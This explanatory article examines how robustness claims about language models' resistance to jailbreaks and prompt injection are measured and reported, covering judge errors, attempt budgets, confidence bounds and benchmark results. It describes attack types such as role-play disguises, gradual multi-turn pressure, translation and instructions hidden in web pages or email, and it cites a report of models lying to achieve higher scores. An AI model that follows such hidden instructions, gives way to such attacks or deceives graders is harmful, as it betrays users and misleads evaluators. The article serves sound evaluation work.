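# Communicating uncertainty about how well AI models resist adversarial pressure

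## What a robustness claim says and how it can be wrong

Companies that build large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, train them to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a chemical weapon or a cyberattack. Some people try to get that help anyway. A model is robust if it keeps behaving safely in a wide range of circumstances, including deliberate attacks. A *robustness claim* is a statement that a particular system withstands particular attackers, who make a particular amount of effort to elicit a particular set of harmful behaviours. Developers publish such claims mostly in *system cards*, the documents in which they report a model's tests and safeguards at release. Government institutes, non-profits and security firms that test models from outside also publish robustness claims.

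Robustness claims often seem to contradict each other. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the attack work of the UK government's AI Security Institute, Davies (2025) observed that models look very easy to break in social media posts and perhaps very hard to break in some company papers. Both impressions can be accurate because the people making the claims have usually tested different things.

### Safeguards and the attacks on them

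Refusal training is one layer of protection among several. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical arrangement of a safety-trained model, a filter on what the user sends, a filter on what the model replies, and monitors that look for misuse. The filters are often AI models themselves, which developers call classifiers. *SoK* (2025), a survey of these outer filters, counts an attack as successful only if it gets past the filter and the model still produces harmful content. From here on, *safeguards* means all of these layers plus limits on who may use the system. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* also includes maintenance safeguards, which are meant to keep the others effective over time.

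A *jailbreak* is an input or conversation that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Some disguise the request with role-play or coded language. Others use sustained pressure, where the user starts with ordinary questions and gradually moves towards the harmful goal. Kumari reports in *Explained* that Microsoft said one such technique could get past safety filters in fewer than ten exchanges. A *narrow jailbreak* unlocks one or a few specific behaviours. A *universal jailbreak* is a reusable method that works on most harmful requests in a domain. It matters more for serious misuse because a long and dangerous project requires many answers.

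In *prompt injection*, an attacker, usually someone other than the user, hides instructions in material the model will process, such as a web page or an email, to make the model act against the user's interests. The security firm Gray Swan runs a public tracker that measures how often these attacks succeed. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports the range of its results: within 15 attacks, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time.

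### The six parts of a complete claim

No one can check or act on the claim "the model resists jailbreaks" without knowing the system version, the behaviours covered, the attacker, the attack budget, the success criterion and the test date.

The system version includes the model, its filters and settings, and how people access it. Davies reports much less progress on models whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) attackers can manipulate directly, since these attackers can remove the guardrails. A result for a hosted service therefore doesn't carry over to a downloadable copy of the same model.

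The time needed to jailbreak a model can vary by a factor of thirty depending on the behaviour tested. Davies's team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model for a narrow category of biological misuse, where the developer had focused its effort, and about ten minutes for other harmful content. A system card can therefore be correct in reporting strong results for biological misuse even if someone gets the same model to produce abusive content.

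The clearest numbers on how much the attacker affects the result come from the AI safety non-profit FAR.AI. Its press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), describes 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided attacks on each of four models. On xAI's Grok 4.5, the random attacks produced 63 universal jailbreaks and the expert-guided attacks produced 385. On Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the counts were 18 and 231. If each attack counts once, the success rate against the same Grok model was about 6% for random attacks and 77% for expert-guided ones.

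The *attack budget* is the number of attempts and the time, money, skill and access that a test allows the attacker. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) calculates the effect of repetition alone. A request that succeeds 1% of the time looks nearly safe in a test with one attempt, but someone who sends it 392 times has a 98% chance of at least one success. Gray Swan's figures are for 15 attacks, while Bengio and colleagues chart prompt-injection rates within ten attempts, so readers can't compare them without an adjustment.

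The success criterion is the rule by which a *judge*, a person or another model, decides whether an attack worked. It also determines the denominator of the *attack success rate*. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that this rate is usually the share of harmful goals that an attacker reached, perhaps after many tries, rather than the share of attacks that succeeded. The test date matters because both attacks and filters change. The AI Security Institute recommends a similar list, asking developers to state the requirement their safeguards should meet, the threat actors they have in mind and their assumptions.

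FAR.AI's result for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 shows why the missing parts matter. According to the subheading of the press release, the model "did not fail once". A fuller claim would be that, in tests published on 29 July 2026, none of 1,500 attacks built from publicly documented techniques worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in any of five risk domains. It would also include the dates of the tests and the state of the filters on those dates. The fuller claim is weaker because an attack that worked on 70% of the requests in a domain would not count as a failure, though most people would call it one.

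### Five sources of uncertainty

Even a complete claim can be wrong, for five separate reasons.

- *Sampling.* Testers try a limited number of requests, and models answer with some randomness. Example: a tester who sees 3 successes in 100 attempts could easily have seen 1 or 6 in another hundred.
- *Errors by the judge.* The judge passes harmful replies or flags harmless ones. Example: a judge model marks a reply as a working recipe when the chemistry in it is nonsense.
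- *Attacks not found*, or *search uncertainty*. A successful attack may exist that the testers never tried. Example: the testers combine sixty public techniques, and the one that works is the sixty-first.
- *Transfer from test to deployment.* The system in use differs from the system under test, or behaves differently. Example: a company builds a customer-service bot on a well-tested model and leaves out the output filter.
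- *Change over time.* The claim was true and has lapsed. Example: someone publishes a new technique a month after release.

Statisticians have standard interval formulas for sampling error, and a margin of error in a system card normally covers only that. Running more tests reduces sampling error but doesn't correct a faulty judge.

Chouldechova and colleagues show how much damage the judge can do. Call the true success rate α. A judge catches some share of the real successes (the true positive rate, TPR) and wrongly flags some share of the failures (the false positive rate, FPR). On average the reported rate is then

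reported rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

In their example, two systems have the same true attack success rate of 0.5, and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each, yet the reported rates are 0.46 and 0.60. These figures imply that the judge catches 76% of real successes on the first system and wrongly counts 16% of failures as successes, against 90% and 30% on the second. The first system looks clearly safer, but the difference comes entirely from the judge's errors. They cite a study where this happened in practice, in which judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours for a harmful one but rarely made that mistake on other models.

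It is harder to quantify how well a robustness result transfers beyond the test. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024) asked the US AI Safety Institute to advise developers on how to communicate this uncertainty to companies that build on their models. Bengio and colleagues add that models increasingly distinguish test settings from real use, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it used to be.

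### What a success proves and what a failure proves

One verified success proves that a weakness exists, however many earlier attempts failed. Chouldechova and colleagues accept this use of red teaming (attacking a system to find its faults) as a kind of "existence proof" that needs no success rate. The success must be verified because some widely used judges mistake invented replies for real ones.

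How severe the weakness is remains open. Instructions that anyone could find with a search engine add little danger. Bengio and colleagues use the term "marginal risk" for the danger that matters, which is the increase over the risk that existing models and other technologies already pose. Developers and outside testers argue about severity more than about whether the attack worked. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave, the head of FAR.AI, and his co-authors complain that laboratories listen to jailbreak reports "but contest severity". The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, has since released a rating scheme. According to Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, it grades jailbreaks by the capability they add, their scope and how easy they are to deploy.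 Anthropic published an early draft of a severity framework when it re-deployed Claude Fable 5.

A failed search is evidence mainly about attackers who resemble the testers. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI (2026) estimates that finding a universal jailbreak on Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with its method would cost more than $14,000, if one exists. It rightly adds that the result is "not a certificate of safety". People who recombine the same public techniques on a similar budget will probably fail too, but the search provides very little evidence about how someone with a new technique would do. Davies said in December 2025 that his team had jailbroken every model it had tried to test. Those were earlier models, so his record doesn't contradict FAR.AI's result, but it is a reason to expect that skilled people with more time would get further.

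Davies's own times need the same care, because time-to-break depends on both the model and the attacks the team already knows. The team broke one model in ten minutes, while another, released six months later, withstood attack for more than seven hours. The ten-minute break was so fast partly because the team already knew a public attack that worked.

### Complacent and alarmist errors

A report contains a *complacent error* if it makes a system seem harder to break than the evidence supports, and an *alarmist error* if it makes a system seem easier to break, or a break seem more harmful, than the evidence supports.

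Reporting ordinary safety scores as if they measured resistance to attack can easily make people complacent. MLCommons, which runs a public jailbreak benchmark, tested 39 models, and all of them scored worse under attack than in their normal safety ratings. A developer who relies on ordinary scores this way may release a dangerous capability behind a filter that a determined person can get past, without adding the second filter that would have stopped that person.

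Chouldechova and colleagues found an example of an alarmist claim in a large jailbreak study by Chu and colleagues. The study used 160 "harmful" prompts, and models complied with between 31% and 52% of them with no jailbreak applied. These rates exaggerate the danger because some of the prompts are not clearly harmful. One, for example, is a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts on political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that complying with one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were clearly harmless. A developer who tightens safeguards in response to numbers like these will block legitimate users. Scale AI's *Fortress* benchmark measures such over-blocking by pairing each adversarial prompt with a benign one and counting how often a model refuses the benign one.

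The same figure can understate or overstate the danger, depending on the attacker. FAR.AI estimated that $58 was enough to find a working universal jailbreak on Grok 4.5. It assumed a low-effort attacker, so the figure may understate the danger from an expert. It also assumed that the attacker has FAR.AI's toolkit, which an amateur would first have to build, so the figure may overstate the danger from an amateur. FAR.AI also warns that its dollar figures aren't market prices.

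### Estimates and precautions

An estimate is a judgement of how likely a break is, while a precaution is a decision that depends on both the estimate and the stakes. Suppose an extra filter costs C and would prevent an attack that would otherwise succeed with probability p and do harm L. On a simple expected-cost view, the filter is worth having whenever p × L is greater than C. If the harm is a thousand times the cost of the filter, any probability above 0.1% is enough, so a developer can consistently think a break very unlikely and still pay for the filter.

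Several developers made a decision of this type in 2025. Bengio and colleagues report that the companies added safeguards after tests before release could not rule out that new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The safeguards were a precaution in case the models could give such help. It is alarmist to take them as proof that the models could, and complacent to take them as proof that nobody can now extract that help. A developer could honestly say "cannot rule out" at a probability of 1% or 60%, so the phrase doesn't provide an estimate.

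## Tests with fixed sets of attacks

A *static benchmark* takes fewer resources than any other test of robustness. It is a list of attacks that testers collect in advance and send to every model. Unlike an adaptive attack, a static attack does not change in response to the model's replies. Testers usually start with a set of harmful goals and wrap each one in several templates, which are reusable disguises for a request. They send each prompt to the model, and a judge marks each reply as a success or a failure for the attacker. In the simplest design, the attack success rate is the number of successes divided by the number of prompts. Anyone who has the list can repeat the test, and its sampling error is the easiest to calculate of any robustness test.

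### Intervals and the zero-failure bound

Suppose x of n prompts succeed, so that the observed rate is p̂ = x/n. Introductory courses teach the margin of error p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), which works badly when successes are rare. For 3 successes in 100 prompts it runs from −0.3% to 6.3%. For no successes it has no width at all, as if the testers had proved the model unbreakable. The Wilson interval avoids both problems. With z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

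[p̂ + z²/2n ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

For 3 successes in 100 it runs from 1.0% to 8.5%.

When no attack succeeds in n independent prompts, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 3/n. If the true success rate is p, the chance of seeing no success is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three or the zero-failure bound, where "failure" means a failure of the safeguards. For 0 successes in 300 prompts, the bound is about 1%. The upper Wilson limit for the same data is 1.3%, mainly because a two-sided interval leaves 2.5% at each end instead of 5% at one. Under the rule of three, a developer who wants to claim a rate below 0.1% needs about 3,000 prompts without a single success.

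The 95% describes the method, which gives a bound above the true rate in at least 95% of repeated tests. People often misread it as the probability that this model's rate is below 1%. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) mentions this misreading as one reason Bayesian methods are attractive, since they do produce such probabilities, but the software package it presents for small tests uses conventional intervals. The choice hardly matters in this example, because a Bayesian analysis that initially treats every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely gives a bound of about 3/(n + 1), which is again 1%.

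### Prompts that share a template

The independence assumption matters far more. Suppose the 300 prompts come from 30 templates, each wrapped around 10 goals. A model that has learned to recognise a template will probably refuse all ten prompts built on it, so the tenth refusal adds little to the first nine. The within-template correlation, ρ, measures how alike these outcomes are, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if all ten always come out the same. With m prompts per template, the effective sample size is

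n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ).

If ρ is 0.5, the denominator is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The 300 prompts are equivalent to about 55 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1% to about 5.5%.

| Assumed correlation within a template | Effective number of prompts | 95% upper bound after no successes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 158 | 1.9% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 30 | 10% |

A test with zero successes can't provide an estimate of ρ, because the estimate compares variation between templates with variation within them, and there is no variation when every outcome is a refusal. The tester has to assume a value and publish it. A reasonable source is an older or weaker model that complied so often on the same templates that the correlation can be measured. Without one, the cautious choice is ρ = 1, which treats the test as 30 observations. Even 30 may be too many if every template uses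 the same ten goals, because outcomes then also cluster by goal.

Hong, Lim and Bae (2026) observe in *Beyond Point Estimates* that people increasingly use performance figures to decide whether a model meets a required standard, and that leaving out the uncertainty is a bigger problem when the data are dependent. With the same 300 refusals, a developer who requires an upper bound below 2% would release the model in this example if ρ is 0.1 but not if ρ is 0.5.

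### Correcting for the judge

The formula that relates the reported rate to the true rate also works backwards. If the tester knows the judge's false-positive rate and its false-negative rate (the share of real successes it misses), then

true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate).

FAR.AI's judge has a false-positive rate of 2.3% and a false-negative rate of 23.6%. Correcting for these errors changes an observed harmful-reply rate of 5% to (5 − 2.3)/(100 − 2.3 − 23.6), or about 3.6%, and makes an observed 2% slightly negative. A model that never produced a harmful reply would still score 2.3% on average with this judge, so nobody can tell an observed 2% from a true rate of zero.

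The same judge makes weak models look better than they are. An observed attack success rate of 30% corresponds to a true rate of about 37%, because the judge misses more successes than it raises false alarms. The two kinds of error cancel at a true rate of about 9%, so uncorrected scores overstate the success rate below that point and understate it above.

The correction adds uncertainty because people must estimate the error rates from hand-labelled replies. If the 2.3% came from 1,000 harmless replies, its Wilson interval is 1.5% to 3.4%, so the corrected figure for an observed 5% could lie between about 2.2% and 4.6%, before allowing for the sampling of prompts. Missed successes also weaken the zero-failure bound. If the judge catches only 76.4% of real successes, the bound for 300 independent prompts rises from 1% to 1.3%, and the bound with a correlation of 0.5 rises from 5.5% to about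 7%.

### Repeated requests and three judges

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, October 2026) shows how much a test's result can depend on the judge. The researchers sent 50 undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small, old open-weight model from Meta. They sent each request 100 times, at the default randomness setting of a popular program for running such models, and counted a request as a success if the model complied at least once.

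Researchers scored the replies to a fixed set of attacks in three ways. A check for refusal phrases, which counts any reply without a stock refusal as a success, gave a success rate of 100%. Some of the replies it counted as successes were incoherent text that happened to contain words from the request. A classifier trained on human preferences gave 80%. A stricter judge, a larger language model instructed to rate how specific and convincing each answer was, gave 50%. One of the researchers also read through replies and, using an informal standard, put the rate at about 42%.

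Sampling error can't explain this spread. The 95% Wilson interval for 25 successes in 50 attempts is 37% to 63%, which includes the manual figure but excludes the other two automated scores. Of the three automated scores, 50% is the most believable, but it is not established, because Nguyen and colleagues don't claim that their differences are statistically significant and hadn't validated the strict judge on their own data.

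Judge errors add up over repeated tries. If a judge wrongly flags 2.3% of harmless replies and the errors are independent, it will flag at least one of 100 harmless replies about 90% of the time. The correction formula uses error rates for single replies, so a tester can't apply it to a best-of-100 score. The tester would have to measure how often the full 100-try procedure gives the wrong verdict on a request.

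The study also shows how little a 0% result can prove. When the researchers made each request only once, the same model scored 0% with all three judges. The zero-failure bound for 50 requests is 6%. If every request had the same chance of success, a rate of only 0.7% per try would produce 50% within 100 tries, so the single-try result was compatible with a model that gives way on half the requests when they are repeated that often. A developer who reported only that result would have made a complacent error, even though the number was accurate.

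The main part of the study tested eight attack methods on three models, and which attacks appeared to work depended on the judge. Translating requests into less widely spoken languages ranked first by the phrase check, with a 96% success rate, and last by the strict judge, with 2.7%. The researchers examined 50 of these replies and found that in 31 the model had only translated the request back into English. The strict judge was more lenient than the classifier on an attack based on fictional scenarios, giving it a 37% success rate where the classifier found no successes.

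### When two success rates can be compared

Developers and researchers mostly use success rates to compare a new model with the old one, one company's model with another's, or a new attack with a known one. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many of these comparisons have no sound basis, and that more data wouldn't help. They treat a success rate as an estimate of the probability that an attack of a certain kind succeeds. Two rates support a comparison if they meet two conditions. *Conceptual coherence* requires that the probabilities would be worth comparing if the testers knew them exactly. *Measurement validity* requires that each rate is a sound measurement of its probability.

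Testers can't check either condition until they have written down what they are trying to measure. Chouldechova and colleagues ask for a threat model that defines the population of harmful goals the test prompts represent, along with the success criterion and the attacker's access and resources.

Chouldechova and colleagues take their main example from a published comparison of two attack methods on a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. A method that samples many replies under different settings scored 0.89, and a method that searches for text to append to the request scored 0.31. The published conclusion was that sampling was more effective. But the sampling method had collected 392 replies to each prompt and submitted the most promising one to the judge, while the search method got a single reply. They liken this to a drug trial that compares two-year survival on the new treatment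 with three-year survival on the old one. A fairer comparison would have counted the search method's best result from 392 of the 500 candidate texts it had generated for each prompt.

They also tested plain repetition by sending the 160 prompts from the study by Chu and colleagues, without any jailbreak, to a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. With 50 tries per prompt at a high randomness setting, at least one reply counted as a success for 83% of the prompts. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods in the original study had scored 88% on that model, and most of the others were below 60%. The judges weren't identical, and some of the prompts are harmless, so both figures are probably too high as measures of danger. Still, most of the success that readers would credit to a sophisticated attack may come from trying 50 times. Anyone who presents a new attack with a best-of-50 score should show that it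 beats 50 plain requests.

Nguyen and colleagues found that changing the number and arrangement of tries could reverse the ranking of two attacks. In their original set-up, an attack that rewrites the request succeeded on 64% of goals and the fictional-scenario attack on 32%. They then limited both to five candidate replies, which also meant cutting the rewriting attack from five parallel searches to one. The rewriting attack now succeeded on 16% of goals and the fictional-scenario attack on 66%. Each ranking is correct only for its own budget.

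Measurement validity most often fails because of the judge, whose error rates can differ between attack methods as well as between models. For example, attacks that confuse a model with meaningless strings may produce more of the invented replies that judges misclassify as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore want testers to report the judge's errors separately for each model and attack method. They are right to ask for this, but it requires a lot of hand-labelling. A benchmark with ten models and ten attacks has a hundred combinations, and each needs enough labelled replies to estimate two error rates.

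### The MLCommons benchmark

MLCommons has tried to apply these principles on a large scale with a benchmark that tests each model twice, once with plain harmful requests and once with the same requests in disguise. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) introduced this design and its main measure, the *resilience gap*, which is the share of safe replies to plain requests minus the share of safe replies under attack. The gap separates the effect of the jailbreak from the harm a model would have done anyway.

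Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) report the benchmark's first full run in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*. It covers eight open-weight models, chosen mainly by download counts, and 264 requests, 24 in each of 11 categories of harm. The team used twelve known single-message attacks. A group of language models acts as the judge, rating whether each reply treats the harmful act as acceptable and whether it gives material help. In most categories, the top rating on either scale is enough for a reply to count as unsafe. The team dropped one attack from the results because the judge couldn't handle it.

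Unsafe replies rose from 11.08% for plain requests to 18.65% under attack, a resilience gap of 7.57 percentage points. The three smaller models had a mean gap of about 21 points, while three of the five larger ones had negative gaps, meaning they gave fewer unsafe replies under attack. Maple and colleagues offer several explanations for the negative gaps: the model may have recognised the jailbreak, failed to understand the disguised request, or replied in a form that the judge couldn't decode. Only the first would be a safety achievement, and the data don't show which is right. The overall gap was 19.8 points in the 2025 version of the test, but the models, requests, attacks and judge have all changed since then, so the team rightly doesn't describe the smaller gap as progress.

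The gaps were widest in the categories where models refuse most firmly. Unsafe replies about violent crime rose from 1.56% to 16.67%, and those about indiscriminate weapons from 3.65% to 17.85%. The 1.56% baseline represents only three unsafe replies out of 192, from eight models answering 24 requests each. Its Wilson interval is 0.5% to 4.5%, but that assumes the replies are independent, and they aren't because all the models answered the same requests. Chance is unlikely to explain the rise to 16.67%, but there are too few replies per model to rank individual models on violent crime. Even if a model gave no unsafe replies to the 24 plain requests in a category, the upper bound on its unsafe rate would be about 12%.

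The requests aren't a random sample either. The team kept only those that drew an unsafe reply from at least two of twelve models in a trial run, ranked them by how many models had replied safely, and had reviewers choose from the top 75 in each category. This is a sensible way to find requests where a jailbreak could make a difference, but it means that 11.08% doesn't estimate how often models misbehave on harmful requests in general.

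The judge's errors are the greatest difficulty. On hand-labelled replies, the judge passed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. With that false-positive rate, a model that never gave an unsafe reply would score about 38%, yet the benchmark's reported score is 18.65%. The correction formula gives −42%, an impossible result, so the judge's error rates must have been different in the main run. The hand-labelled replies were probably harder to judge on average. The set had 859 replies from 15 requests, ten attacks and twelve models, or about seven for each combination of attack and model. A single reviewer labelled all but 40 of them.

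Maple and colleagues warn against treating the absolute rates as precise and rely on relative grades instead. They divide each model's unsafe rate by a reference model's, reasoning that errors common to both will partly cancel. However, division doesn't remove the effect of false positives. Suppose the reference model's true rate is 2% and another model's is 8%. The true ratio is 4, which gets the lowest grade, "Poor". Even with a much more accurate judge, with a false positive rate of 2.3% and a false negative rate of 23.6%, the measured rates would be about 3.8% and 8.2%. The ratio would then be 2.2 and the grade "Fair". Subtraction, as in the resilience gap, removes the amount that false positives add to both rates if they are equally common in both conditions, but false positives and false negatives still shrink the gap.

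The 264 plain requests are also too few to support the top grade for baseline safety. "Excellent" requires an unsafe rate of at most 0.1%. A model with no unsafe replies to these requests would earn that grade, although the upper bound on its unsafe rate would be 1.1%.

### Statistical models and official guidance

When a judge's errors vary with the kind of reply, a single pair of error rates isn't enough. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025) at the AI Security Institute propose estimating the errors and the result together. *Skewed Score* fits a Bayesian regression in which each score depends on who gave it (a person or an automated judge) and on features of the item, such as the length of the reply and the model that wrote it. The regression shows, for example, whether the automated judge scores long replies higher than people do, and it can estimate the difference between two models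 while allowing for that bias. The method still needs human scores and can only find biases that the analyst included in the regression.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends a related approach for the variation between questions. NIST's *New Report* summarises its February 2026 publication AI 800-3, which distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, a model's performance on the test questions, from *generalized accuracy*, its performance on the wider population of similar questions. The interval for generalized accuracy is wider because it also accounts for chance in the choice of test questions. Two models can differ clearly on a benchmark even if the evidence doesn't show which is better on questions of that type in general.

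Readers of a jailbreak score nearly always want the generalized figure rather than the result on the benchmark itself. Here, that figure is the 1% bound on the success rate of other prompts like the 300 that failed. To estimate generalized accuracy, NIST suggests mixed models, a kind of regression that gives each question its own difficulty and assumes that the difficulties follow a common distribution. These models separate the variation between questions from the inconsistency of a model's answers to the same question. They are hierarchical, meaning that they place individual results inside larger groups, so a tester could add templates as another level and estimate the within-template correlation directly, provided that some of the attacks had succeeded. When NIST analyzed 22 language models on three benchmarks, mixed models often produced narrower intervals than simpler methods. They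 also require more assumptions, which NIST wants evaluators to disclose.

This guidance was written for ordinary benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until 31 March 2026 on AI 800-2, a draft with a section on analysing and reporting results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) builds on that draft. It recommends checking automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample, which applies directly to jailbreak judges, but its scope excludes safeguard testing and the interpretation of results.

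A report on a fixed set of attacks should give the rate for the most successful attack beside the average. In an ordinary benchmark, an average over questions is a fair summary if users will ask questions of all those kinds, but attackers don't choose their methods at random, and they will drop one that fails. In the MLCommons results, the average unsafe rate under attack was 18.65%, but role-play and template attacks reached 35.7%, while encoding tricks were among the methods between 12% and 15%. Someone who has read about jailbreaks will start with role-play. The highest of eleven noisy rates will tend to overstate that attack's true rate, so testers should rerun that attack on new prompts before publishing the figure.

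For the test with 300 prompts and no successes, a developer could write:

"On 1 October 2026 we sent our system, with its filters on, 300 prompts made by combining 30 published jailbreak templates with 10 requests for help with cyberattacks. We took one reply to each, and our judge counted none as harmful. The judge misses about 24% of harmful replies, and we assume a correlation of 0.5 between prompts that share a template. Given both, the 95% upper bound on the success rate for similar prompts is about 7%. We did not test repeated requests or attackers who adapt to the system's replies."

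## Automated attackers with a budget

An automated attacker is a program, usually built around a language model, that writes attacks, sends them to a target and has a judge score the replies. It can make thousands of attempts for the price of the computing, so its success rate means little without the number of attempts. Zou's *Current State of AI Agent Security* gives two figures for a public competition in which people attacked 50 AI agents. The attack success rate was 100% over the crowd's many attempts, but only about 4% of individual chats produced a violation. Automated attacks show the same gap between success over many attempts and success in a single one.

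### Success as a function of attempts

Suppose a test with one attempt per harmful goal finds a success rate of 1%. If every attempt at every goal has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts at a goal succeeds 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63% of the time. If instead attempts always succeed for 1% of goals and never succeed for the rest, the rate stays at 1% however many attempts the attacker makes. In general, if each attempt at a goal succeeds with probability p, the chance of success within k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, and the reported rate is the average of this chance over all the goals.

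Real models usually fall between these extremes. The last column of the table assumes that attacks almost never succeed for most goals and succeed easily for a few (p follows a beta distribution with parameters 0.1 and 9.9).

| Attempts per goal | Every goal at 1% | 1% of goals always give way | Goals vary widely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% | 7% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% | 22% |
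| 1,000 | almost 100% | 1% | 37% |

A tester can't tell these cases apart by trying a million goals once each. The tester has to attack the same goals repeatedly and publish the whole curve. This doesn't require a new test for every budget. If c of n independent attempts at a goal succeeded, the chance of at least one success in a random selection of k attempts is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With one success in 100 attempts, the estimate for ten attempts is 10%. The tester averages these estimates over goals, and gets an interval by repeatedly drawing whole goals at random from the test and recalculating the average. Drawing single attempts would make the interval too narrow, because attempts at the same goal resemble each other. If each attempt builds on the last, the order matters and the formula no longer applies.

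Anthropic has published curves of this kind for prompt injection. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every scenario had been equally vulnerable, 4.7% per attempt would have produced 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred. The actual rate was close to this at ten attempts but much lower at a hundred, so some scenarios must have been far more resistant than others. Someone who had seen only the first two figures would have greatly overestimated the third.

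The setting matters as much as the number of attempts. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) reports a 17.8% attack success rate for a single attempt on an agent that operates a computer through its screen, without extra safeguards. After 200 attempts, the rate was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a coding environment, 200 attempts produced no successes. A buyer who read only the coding result would badly underestimate the same model's vulnerability when it operates a computer.

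The testers again allowed up to 200 attempts in coding environments when evaluating Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, according to *Gray Swan*, a digest of the security firm's part in that evaluation. The digest also reports that Gray Swan and Anthropic found and corrected grading errors in a benchmark of 19 prompt-injection scenarios, and that the published rates use the corrected grades. Anyone comparing them with rates from earlier cards needs to know which grading those used.

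Other developers' figures are harder to place on a curve. VentureBeat compared two published measures that looked alike. It found that one was a score against known attacks on a single surface, while the other was the success rate per attempt of an attacker that adapted in real time, across 129 browser environments. Google's launch materials for Gemini 3 described stronger resistance to prompt injection without giving a number.

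Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, launched in December 2026, at least fixes the budget at 15 attacks. iAfrica reports 2.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, compared with 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon, with Anthropic's models close behind. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. The gap between 2.5% and 64.7% is too large for any plausible sampling error to explain, but ranking two models on a 0.2-point gap requires knowing how many scenarios it is based on.

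Even with a fixed budget, a single success rate doesn't show how the rate changes with more attacks. If all scenarios were equally hard, Argon's attack success rate of 2.3% within 15 attacks would imply about 0.16% per attack and 14% within 100. If a few scenarios account for all the successes, the rate within 100 could still be 2.3%. Gray Swan could settle this by publishing the rates at 1, 5 and 15 attacks.

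Gray Swan pays for these public evaluations itself and controls the findings, but it also tests models for Anthropic and developed 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks with Nvidia. Nvidia's own model had the worst prompt-injection result, which is some reassurance that the partnership did not favor Nvidia.

### Extrapolating to rare failures

No test can include as many requests as a popular model receives in a day, so any claim about rare failures in use relies on extrapolation. Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) proposed a method for extrapolating in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. For many queries of one kind, they estimate the probability that each query produces the unwanted behaviour, which can be tiny without being zero. They find that the largest of these probabilities grow in a regular way as the number of queries rises.

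Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a dangerous answer, the riskiest of 1,000 has one in 100,000, and the riskiest of 10,000 has one in 10,000. If the pattern continues, the riskiest of 100,000 would have a chance of about one in 1,000. The tester would probably never have seen a dangerous answer. Jones and colleagues report useful forecasts for up to a thousand times as many queries as they tested.

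The forecast assumes that future queries come from the same population as the tested ones, that the pattern among the riskiest queries continues beyond the data, and that the developer doesn't change the model or its filters. The first assumption may be roughly right for ordinary users, but it is wrong for attackers, who look for queries unlike the tested ones and share those that work. A forecast from ordinary queries is therefore likely to underestimate the risk from attackers. A forecast from one attack program's prompts applies to that program given more time, but is of little use for predicting the results of a different program.

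In *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) measure the hidden probability of a harmful reply more directly. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). Testers often have the model take the most probable token each time, so they see only one reply. Kapoor and colleagues also follow the other likely tokens, which gives a tree of possible replies, and have a judge mark each branch as harmful or safe. Adding up the probabilities of the harmful branches gives the chance of a harmful reply within that tree.

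They applied this to four small open-weight models and 100 harmful behaviours. All four had a success rate of 0% when they took the most probable token. The hidden scores ranged over about two orders of magnitude. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 scored 0.004, and a 7-billion-parameter model from Mistral scored 0.211.

The Mistral model was the most fragile of the three without an attacker but the least fragile with one. When the researchers took the worst of 18 jailbreak templates, it scored 0.78, while both Qwen models scored about 0.91. This reversal is a good reason not to extrapolate from plain requests to disguised ones. By the ordinary measure, with repeated sampling, at least one template broke every behaviour on these three models, so their success rates rose from 0% without an attacker to 100% with one, and neither rate distinguishes the models from each other.

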